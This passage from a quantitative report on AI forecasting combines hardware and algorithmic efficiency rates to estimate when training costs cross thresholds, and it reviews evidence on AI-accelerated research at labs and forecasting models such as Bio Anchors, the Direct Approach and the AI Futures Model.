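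Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how fast algorithms could improve if the supply of chips stayed nearly fixed. Measurements made while computation is growing overstate that rate, because they include gains that new algorithms would not have produced in runs of the old size. Davidson accepts that scale dependence has this effect but thinks it is probably small.

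The size of the error depends on how much computation grows between the two dates. Suppose mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1× gain in a small run and a 4× gain in a large one. A laboratory that waits to measure the gain until its runs are a thousand times larger will record 4×, although most of that came from the growth in computation. Davidson guesses that laboratories compare each new model with their previous methods every few months, when their runs have grown much less.

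He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then work out how much computation the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. They would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain at the 2025 scale is 2.5×.

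The unrounded estimate of 3.3× is a third too high. If the company measured quarterly instead and its improvements arrived evenly through the year, the yearly estimate would be only about 7% too high (own calculation).

This is a good defence of figures that laboratories calculate for themselves at short intervals, if they do. Davidson can only guess whether they do, and he asks companies to publish the data. It is a weaker defence of published estimates that compare models or methods many years apart. It also applies to runs that stay the same size, whereas the run in the $100,000 example keeps shrinking. And measuring more often can't show whether researchers would have found the same algorithms with less computation for experiments.

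### When a historical rate still applies

For a fixed capability, the safest rates to add to a hardware-only forecast come from the computation developers needed to reach that capability at different dates, such as the 8.6× per year for GPT-4's level. Developers reached that level with smaller and smaller training runs, so the rate already reflects any savings they lost by training at a smaller size. It can still be wrong for runs far smaller than those in the data. A rate calculated by comparing frontier models with a 2012 design doesn't account for those lost savings and is probably too high for a developer with a small budget.

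The developer in the forecast can have a fixed budget because others pay for most of the research. But those others have to keep increasing their computation about as fast as they did when the rate of algorithmic progress was measured. A forecast that combines *a* = 3 with falling chip prices for a company with $100,000 therefore assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors will keep up that growth, even though the formula doesn't include their budgets.

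If the hardware-only baseline instead describes a world where those laboratories stop raising their budgets, adding the historical rate is a mistake. The bottom row of the table gives *a* as 1.3× to 1.8× per year in that case, which moves the $100,000 date from the start of 2031 to between mid-2033 and autumn 2036. The date could be later still, because slower chip sales would also reduce *h* if chip prices follow a learning curve.

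## How changing and uncertain rates move the date

The calculations so far keep *h* and *a* fixed until the crossing. In practice both change from year to year. Each year's improvements close part of the gap, and the cost reaches the threshold when the parts add up to *G*:

(ln *h*₁ + ln *a*₁) + (ln *h*₂ + ln *a*₂) + (ln *h*₃ + ln *a*₃) + … = *G*,

where the subscripts number the years. If the rates change continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

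∫₀^*T* [ln *h*(*t*) + ln *a*(*t*)] d*t* = *G*.

With constant rates, this reduces to the earlier formula, *T* × (ln *h* + ln *a*) = *G*.

The crossing date depends only on total improvement, so a short burst or lull has a limited effect. Chip price-performance barely rose until mid-2024 and then doubled yearly, but constant growth of 1.40× per year would have reached the same level by the end of 2025. A lasting or self-reinforcing change in the rate can move the date much further.

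### A rate that doubles and a rate that fades

In the running example, the cost of a $105 million training run has to fall to $100,000, so *G* is 6.96. With *h* at 1.49 and *a* at 3, this takes 4.6 years. Suppose instead that ln *a* starts at ln 3 and is multiplied by a factor *k* each year. By year *T*, algorithms have contributed

ln 3 × (*k*^*T* − 1) ÷ ln *k*.

If ln *a* doubles each year, *k* is 2 and the condition for the crossing is

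0.399 × *T* + 1.585 × (2^*T* − 1) = 6.96.

No simple formula gives *T*, but by trial and error it is about 2.3 years. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so *a* rises from 3× per year at the start to 9× after one year, 81× after two and about 200× by the crossing.

If ln *a* halves each year, the condition is

0.399 × *T* + 1.585 × (1 − 2^(−*T*)) = 6.96,

and the crossing takes about 13.5 years. The expression in brackets never exceeds 1, so algorithms can never contribute more than 1.585, which is a 4.9-fold saving in total. Chips have to close the rest of the gap at the hardware-only pace. A 4.9-fold saving is worth about four years of chip progress, and the wait drops from 17.4 years to 13.5.

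| Path of algorithmic progress, starting at 3× per year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None (hardware only) | 17.4 years | late 2043 |
| ln *a* halves every year | 13.5 years | late 2039 |
| ln *a* halves every three years | 7.6 years | end of 2033 |
| Constant | 4.6 years | start of 2031 |
| ln *a* doubles once, immediately, then stays constant | 2.7 years | start of 2029 |
| ln *a* doubles every year | 2.3 years | August 2028 |

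(Own calculations, with *h* at 1.49.)

Algorithmic progress at a constant rate shortens the wait by a fixed fraction, but if the rate halves every year, it shortens the wait by four years at most. For a millionfold fall in cost, the wait is 35 years without algorithmic progress, 9 years with a constant rate, 31 years with a rate that halves every year, and 3.2 years with a rate that doubles every year (own calculations). For more distant thresholds, a forecaster needs to know more about how long the current rate will last.

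### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a changing rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

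The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

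METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace (own calculation). Outsiders can't check METR's guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

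The index measures capability, which depends on both training computation and algorithms, so a doubling of its growth does not mean that ln *a* doubled. If only algorithmic progress sped up, its rate must have more than doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the increase at about 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her range follows from the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If that share was half, the contribution of algorithms must have risen from 0.5 to 1.5 times the earlier total, a threefold increase. If it was two-thirds, their contribution must have risen 2.5 times (own calculation).

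Multiplying ln 3 by 2.5 to 3 gives a rate of 16× to 27× per year, which would bring the $100,000 crossing in about two years. With the 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers, *a* would be 6× to 7× and the wait about three years. If *a* had been 6× before the 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up, as Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models, it would now be 88× to 216× (own calculations). Those rates exceed even MIRI's weighted average for catch-up progress, which some readers already found too high. Part of the gain in test scores may therefore not reflect any saving in training computation.

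The two-year figure also assumes that a developer with $100,000 can use Anthropic's methods. Anthropic told METR it had redacted information that could help other developers speed up, so they may have to wait for those methods or rediscover them.

### One step up or a continuing climb

Whether ln *a* doubles once or every year makes little difference to the date of the $100,000 run, but a large difference for distant thresholds. A millionfold fall in cost takes 5.3 years with a single doubling and 3.2 years with yearly doubling (own calculation).

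In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offered an undramatic explanation of METR's finding. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The best scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, and the overall frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally was.

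Earlier data also fit a step change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. On three of four measures of capability, progress had sped up, and the best forecasts overall came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

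Several curves that keep bending upward forecast nearly as well, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration. The data also cover a limited range of work. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

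The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, are the main evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models' scores alone could fit a one-time improvement when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate, but he argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Those scores are less useful against nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting higher slope.

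Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much more AI speeds up research each year. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computation for experiments, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that labour now has to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain.

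A one-time gain of that kind would speed up progress only temporarily. At the growth rates used earlier, 5× per year for research computation and 1.6× for staff, research output grows 2.8× per year by Cotra's rule. Algorithmic efficiency grew 3× per year, so it rises roughly in proportion to research output. If AI made staff ten times as productive once and then stopped improving, research output would jump 3.2-fold and efficiency would eventually be about 3.4 times higher than otherwise. The cost would then fall to $100,000 at most ten months earlier (own calculation).

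AI therefore has to keep making researchers more productive just to sustain the faster pace, and has to raise their productivity at an increasing rate for the pace to double again. Cotra thinks this feedback could be very rapid. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding supports using a higher rate for about a year, but it is little evidence for using one over five years.

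In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt reported at the time that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. According to The News International, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

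The two statements are compatible, because AI can do much more of the research while overall progress stays steady if each further improvement takes more work to find. Google's models may also have become more helpful by November, but Kavukcuoglu's remark is too general to quantify. Applying Anthropic's speed-up to every leading developer would be premature.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

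A sevenfold change would greatly change a forecast if it applied to *a*, but it is measured against an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. From 2022 to November 2026, the fitted lines imply an average fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier slope (own calculation).

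OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Several larger training runs could then have followed in quick succession. Ordinary human research and delayed spending would then explain the break, even if AI sped nothing up. We can't tell from the loss alone whether this explanation is right, because both better algorithms and larger runs reduce it.

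Mowshowitz also reports concerns about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and the company acknowledges the sample is small.

Loss also misses gains from post-training, as with the Claude Sonnet models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If leading private models behave similarly, roughly half of their progress would not appear in a chart of loss.

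A forecast can also err in the other direction, by raising *a* too much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend in 2026, but two indexes of capability do not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone explains the mismatch, a sevenfold faster fall in loss isn't a good reason to raise *a* sevenfold, even on a logarithmic scale.

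### How much improvement is left

Any rate of progress eventually runs into limits. If chips can improve by at most a factor *M*_h from today's level, and algorithms by at most *M*_a, the cost can reach the threshold only if

ln *M*_h + ln *M*_a ≥ *G*.

Energy use is one limit on how far chips can improve. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as the processors of the time. The estimate starts from the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit and allows for losses in a chip's transistors and wires.

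The $105 million run takes about 70 million H100-hours. At 700 watts per chip, it would use 49 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing $4.9 million at 10 cents each, excluding cooling. Even if the chips were free, the run would cost more than $100,000 until chips used about 49 times less energy per FLOP. At the 200-fold limit, the electricity would cost about $25,000. The hardware-only crossing in 2043 is physically possible, but it would use up most of the remaining improvement in conventional chips (own calculations).

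Adding algorithmic progress removes most of this difficulty. At *a* = 3, the run needs 165 times fewer FLOP on the crossing date, and the electricity would cost about $30,000 even if chips became no more energy-efficient.

A limit on energy use does not limit price, because manufacturers could still make chips more cheaply. But if price-performance also stopped improving at 200 times today's level, the hardware-only cost would level off at $525,000 and never reach the threshold. The date in the combined forecast at *a* = 3 would not change, because that forecast needs chips to improve only 6.4-fold (own calculations).

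In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, research makes hardware more efficient only up to a limit that users can adjust. The model also accounts for limited energy and for the heat that a very large amount of computation would release. These constraints matter mainly for projections in which computation grows enormously.

The ceiling on algorithms is much harder to estimate, since no law of physics sets the least computation that learning requires. Human learning provides a rough comparison. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. At that rate, 20 years of learning take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 160 times less than the 10²⁶ FLOP run, and almost exactly what the run would need on the crossing date at *a* = 3.

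At the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range, human learning takes 16,000 times less computation than the run, and at the high end only 1.6 times less (own calculations). The brain may not be the limit, either. Evolution shaped it before any learning began, so human learning appears to need less computation than it would from scratch. Language models absorb far more facts than any person, and some of their computation may go to knowledge that a narrower model wouldn't need.

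The comparison with human learning is most useful as a check on long extrapolations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts progress in training efficiency at about 3× per year and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds another 3×. Five years at the combined 9× would reduce 10²⁶ FLOP to less than 2 × 10²¹, below even the low estimate for 20 years of human learning (own calculation). This may be possible, but a forecast that depends on it assumes a learning method more efficient than any known. Some post-training gains also come from using more computation at inference, so they don't reduce the cost of training by the full amount.

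### From uncertain rates to uncertain dates

The rates are uncertain even if they stay constant. Epoch AI's 90% interval for *h* is 1.36× to 1.66× per year, which puts the hardware-only crossing 22.6 years away at the low end and 13.7 years away at the high end. Ho's 80% interval for *a* is far wider, at 2× to 50×. With *h* fixed at 1.49×, the combined crossing is 6.4 years away at the low end of that interval and 1.6 years away at the high end (own calculations).

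On a logarithmic scale, the interval for algorithms is 16 times as wide as the one for hardware, yet the range of dates is about half as wide: 4.8 years instead of 8.9. The reason is that the wait is *G* divided by the total rate, *r* = ln *h* + ln *a*. A small error in the rate, Δ*r*, changes the wait by approximately

Δ*T* ≈ −(*G* ÷ *r*²) × Δ*r*.

Because *r* is squared, the same error in the rate shifts the date much less when the total rate is high. If the true rate is 0.1 lower than assumed, or about 10% less improvement each year, the hardware-only crossing comes 5.8 years later. The delay is four months at *a* = 3 and five weeks at *a* = 10 (own calculations).

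The combined forecast spans fewer years than the hardware-only forecast, but it is less certain relative to its length. Its latest date is four times as far away as its earliest, compared with 1.65 times for hardware alone. Someone deciding whether to prepare within two years would find the combined range very wide.

Letting *h* vary as well makes little difference. The wait is 7.0 years if both rates are at the bottom of their intervals, and still about 1.6 years if both are at the top. If the errors are independent, the two rates are less likely to reach these extremes together than either is to reach its own. But the errors may not be independent, because a slowdown in spending could reduce both rates.

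### Why the average rate gives the wrong average date

Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 2× or 50×. The wait is then either 6.4 or 1.6 years, and the average wait is 4.0 years. Averaging the two values of *a* first gives 26× and a wait of 1.9 years. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 10× and a wait of 2.6 years, which is still shorter than the 4.0-year average (own calculations).

The average date is later because a fivefold slowdown in progress delays the crossing more than a fivefold speedup brings it forward. Going from 10× to 2× adds 3.8 years, while going from 10× to 50× removes only one. Scenarios with very little progress therefore have a large effect on the average. If a forecaster gives constant 3× progress a 90% chance and no further algorithmic progress a 10% chance, the average wait rises from 4.6 to 5.9 years, but the most likely date stays the same (own calculation).

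Medians avoid the problem because a higher *a* always gives an earlier date, so the median value of *a* gives the median date when *h* is known. The ends of an interval convert the same way, with the high end of *a* giving the early end of the wait. If *a* has a median of 10× and an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, the median wait is 2.6 years and its 80% interval is 1.6 to 6.4 years.

### How errors grow with the length of the forecast

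These intervals assume that each rate is fixed but imprecisely measured. Progress also varies from year to year, so forecasts would still be imperfect even if the average rate were known exactly. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied both kinds of error using historical data on 53 technologies.

They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. If the shocks are independent and a typical one has size *K*, the variance of the forecast error after *τ* years is

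*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*),

where *m* is the number of years of past data used to estimate the average. The first term comes from future shocks. They partly cancel out, so on their own they would make the typical error grow with the square root of time. The second term comes from having estimated the wrong average rate, an error that accumulates every year. It becomes the larger of the two once the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back.

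Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past data, compared them with what followed, and found that the errors fitted the same pattern for very different technologies. They had to allow for good years tending to follow good years and bad years tending to follow bad ones, which makes the errors larger than the simple formula implies.

The hardware-only forecast puts the crossing 17.4 years away. If a typical yearly shock is 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, or about 16%, a forecast based on 15 years of past data, as in the older GPU study, has a typical error of a factor of 2.5 in the final cost, or about 2.3 years in the crossing date. With only three years of data, as in Epoch AI's latest series, the typical error is a factor of 5, or about 4.1 years (own calculations). This is another reason to give the older, slower estimate of *h* substantial weight in a long forecast.

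Errors have less time to build up in a combined forecast. Even if its yearly shocks were more than three times as large, at 0.5, a forecast based on ten years of data would have a typical error of about ten months in the 4.6-year wait (own calculation). This assumes the long-run average rate stays the same. The error could be much larger if AI keeps speeding up research or if algorithmic progress fades.

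## Forecasting models that combine the two

Forecasts of transformative AI use the same arithmetic as the $100,000 example, but nobody has yet built the system whose cost they project. Researchers therefore have to estimate the threshold as well as the rates, and their methods differ widely.

### Biological anchors

The best-known of these models is "biological anchors", or Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra developed in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its threshold is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explains that better algorithms lower this requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the size of the largest training run. The forecast date is when the largest training run reaches the requirement.

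Cotra estimated the requirement from biology in several ways. The lowest estimate, the "lifetime anchor", starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. She multiplied this by about 1,000 because she expected machine learning to be less efficient than the brain. The highest estimate counts the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. The estimates in between are based on how much training a brain-sized neural network would need, which depends on whether it has to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability over these estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

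She assumed that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years (1.32× per year) and that the computation needed would halve every two to three years (1.26× to 1.41× per year). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance that someone could afford the training run by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

The central estimate of the computation required was about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the largest run of 2020. If better algorithms halved the requirement every two and a half years, they would account for nearly four of the twelve by 2052. Without algorithmic progress, the crossing would come in about 2067 if physical computation kept growing at its average pace in the model, or in about 2084 if budgets had stopped growing by 2052 and only chips improved after that (own calculations).

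### The halving time that was too long

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because researchers can work directly on an existing benchmark, but not on a transformative task that no model yet performs. An AI model that could perform such a task might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on her halving time estimate than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

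Later measurements moved in the opposite direction, to nine months for image classifiers and 8.4 months for language models. The frontier rate of 6× per year is equivalent to under five months. Her range is entirely outside the 95% interval for language models and mostly outside the one for image classifiers. Steven Byrnes's 30% a year is close to her figure, but it excludes improvements in data.

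The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Ajeya Cotra's assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with figures from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but assumed algorithms would improve about 1.3× a year, while the measured rate was about 3×. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year overall, and it grew 10.7×. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale (own calculation).

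Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time explains only about 30% of her error on algorithms, and the rest was already in the 16-month figure (own calculation). Astral Codex Ten suggests that AlexNet was a misleading choice because it was an easy target for which the simplest savings had already been made, and progress was faster on harder tasks.

The error shifted the forecast date by about 20 years. At 10.7× a year, twelve orders of magnitude take less than twelve years, which puts the crossing in about 2032 instead of 2052 (own calculation).

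In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. She had mainly revised the threshold, deciding that a model able to automate AI research would be transformative enough and might not need expensive training on long tasks. She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. That error alone was equivalent to about two and a half years at the original model's average pace (own calculation).

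### A threshold from prediction errors

Epoch AI based its 2023 forecast on the "Direct Approach", which replaces the brain with a measurement of how well language models imitate people. It uses the scaling law from the Chinchilla study,

*L* = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−*α*) + *B* × *D*^(−*β*),

where *L* is the model's loss, *N* its number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms measure how much the model's writing still differs from a person's. As they shrink, a judge has to read more text to tell the two apart.

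The threshold is the training computation at which an expert could no longer reliably distinguish a model's scientific work from a human's. An ideal judge could tell the two apart after reading less text than a person would need, so Epoch AI multiplies the ideal judge's reading length by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53. For example, if a person needed to read a typical paper of 5,600 tokens, an ideal judge would need about 106 (own calculation). The factor comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

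AI probably doesn't need flawless imitation to automate research, so Epoch AI treats the compute that flawless imitation would require as a soft upper limit. It then moves every estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰ FLOP.

The simulations gave a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. The model starts with algorithmic progress at the computer-vision rate of 2.5× per year, then adjusts it for how well such progress carries over to transformative AI. The main text gives spending growth of 146% to 246% a year, but the appendix gives about 63%, apparently left over from an older version. The main text's range fits later events better, since its upper end is about 3.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI now measures.

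Epoch AI does not report a forecast without algorithmic progress. With each input at its median, removing algorithmic progress moves the date from 2029 to about 2032 using the rates in the main text, or 2034 using those in the appendix. The 2029 median implies a threshold of roughly 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP with 2023 algorithms (own calculations). Much of the difference between this forecast and the Bio Anchors forecast therefore comes from Epoch AI's lower threshold.

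### When AI does part of the research

The models described so far set the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress in advance, however capable AI becomes. In Davidson's model, these rates depend on research spending and on AI gradually taking over some of the researchers' work. His central threshold for AI that could do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

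He added an earlier threshold, at which AI could readily do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. His best guess, given in the abstract of his report for Open Philanthropy, is that getting from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. Davidson expects effective compute to grow by more than 5× a year in this period, and possibly by as much as 100×. The increase would take 5.7 years at 5× a year and two years at 100× a year (own calculations).

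He conservatively estimates that automating 20% of the tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3-fold, and automating 40% about 1.8-fold. Research gets faster as AI takes over more tasks, and in his simulations this feedback shortened the transition from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5.

The model's median date was 2043, about ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors despite the higher threshold. The effect of algorithmic progress is hard to isolate, because without it AI would also contribute less to research. Removing only Davidson's initial 1.3× a year of algorithmic progress delays the median to about 2049, and losing part of the feedback from AI to research would delay it further (own calculation).

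Astral Codex Ten also describes a 2025 rerun by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's measured rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Constant growth of 10.7× a year would reach 10³⁶ FLOP in late 2032 (own calculation). Feedback therefore seems to bring the date in the rerun forward by only two or three years, much less than correcting the rates does.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, extends the feedback to the whole economy. One module converts investment into effective compute, through more chips and research on hardware and software. A second uses effective compute to calculate the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each task. A third calculates economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users choose how much computation full automation requires, so GATE is a tool for comparing scenarios and does not forecast a single date.

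Removing algorithmic progress from GATE would delay the crossing of cost thresholds by more than the lost efficiency alone suggests, because AI would automate fewer tasks, the economy would grow more slowly, and less money would be available for chips. The size of this effect depends on GATE's idealised investor, a planner who chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over time. Real companies may invest less because competitors share the benefits of their research, which GATE can account for with an optional setting, or more because they are racing. GATE also represents algorithmic progress as one number that is the same for training runs of every size, which contradicts the evidence that the benefits of some innovations depend on scale.

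### Forecasting the automation of AI research

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It simulates the feedback from AI to research in more detail than the group's previous model. At release, it predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because AI speeds up research less in the new model before coding is fully automated.

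*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first threshold as an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The group had been estimating the effective compute this requires from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. But nobody knows what task length would be enough, so in August 2026 they added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

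A simplified version of the last method is a crossing-time calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as productive, that the gain above 1× doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times the productivity. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

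The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value. METR's study of programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought selection effects had biased this estimate downward. Starting from 1.2× moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04× moves it to spring 2030 (own calculations). After considering all the evidence, the three forecasters gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Eli Lifland, who gave the latest median, had an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

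The calculation has no separate term for algorithms. Removing algorithmic progress would delay the forecast date from May 2028 to about mid-2029 (own calculation). This estimate assumes that the gain depends only on effective compute, and that effective compute grows at the frontier rates of 15.6× a year with algorithmic progress and 5.2× without it.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, switched to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and brought their forecast date forward. All of them now expect to see it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The milestone is reached when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the median for this milestone at the end of 2028.

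The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed-up by November. When the group kept only the simulations that matched this figure, the median date for the new milestone became February 2027. Also requiring the simulations to match an estimate of 1.2× for May made the date later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler projections that assumed no further speed-up from AI mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

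A 2027 date therefore depends on the recent pace but not on further automation. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3× to 3×, so a median of February 2027 seems too precise. The simulations that pass the filter are also ones the group considered very unlikely three months earlier, which suggests that part of the model is wrong, though the group could not determine which part.

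### A price instead of a capability

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, avoid estimating what a new capability requires. Their paper, released in June and later revised, asks how much it will cost to run a workload that AI can already do. Multiplying 1.5× a year for hardware by 3× for algorithms gives 4.5×, which they round down to "at least 4×". A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost

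$1,000,000,000 ÷ 4⁶ ≈ $244,000

after six years, about $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten.

With only the 1.5× a year from hardware, the workload would still cost about $88 million after six years and would take more than 20 years to fall to $250,000 (own calculations). The paper cites the AlexNet studies for its 3×, but those found 1.7× and 2.5×. The 3× is closer to the estimates for language models and to the rate for running open-weight models. The paper also warns that the most useful work may keep moving to larger models, so total spending on AI need not fall.

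The table compares the dates, using the simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The last column contains this report's own calculations.

| Model | Threshold | Date with algorithmic progress | Date without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | About 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms | 2052 | 2067 to 2084 |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Scientific writing that experts can't tell from a human's | 2029 | 2032 to 2034 |
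| Davidson (2023) | 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms | 2043 | 2049 or later |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Programmers 20 times as productive | May 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | $1 billion workload for $250,000 | 6 years | Over 20 years |

Algorithmic progress brings the crossing date forward by the fewest years in the Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model, although it still accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth in effective compute in those models (own calculation).

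### Can today's methods define the threshold?

All the capability forecasts in the table assume that current methods would eventually work with enough computation. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacks that assumption in an imagined conversation with Moravec and later forecasters. He argues that the date depends on how much computation is available, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but the second is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about the third.

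Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the required IQ today. Similarly, the crossing-time formula can't give a date if *G* is unknown, even with an exact value for the rate. He expected whoever first built human-level AI to use a method for which Cotra's estimates would be "wildly inapplicable".

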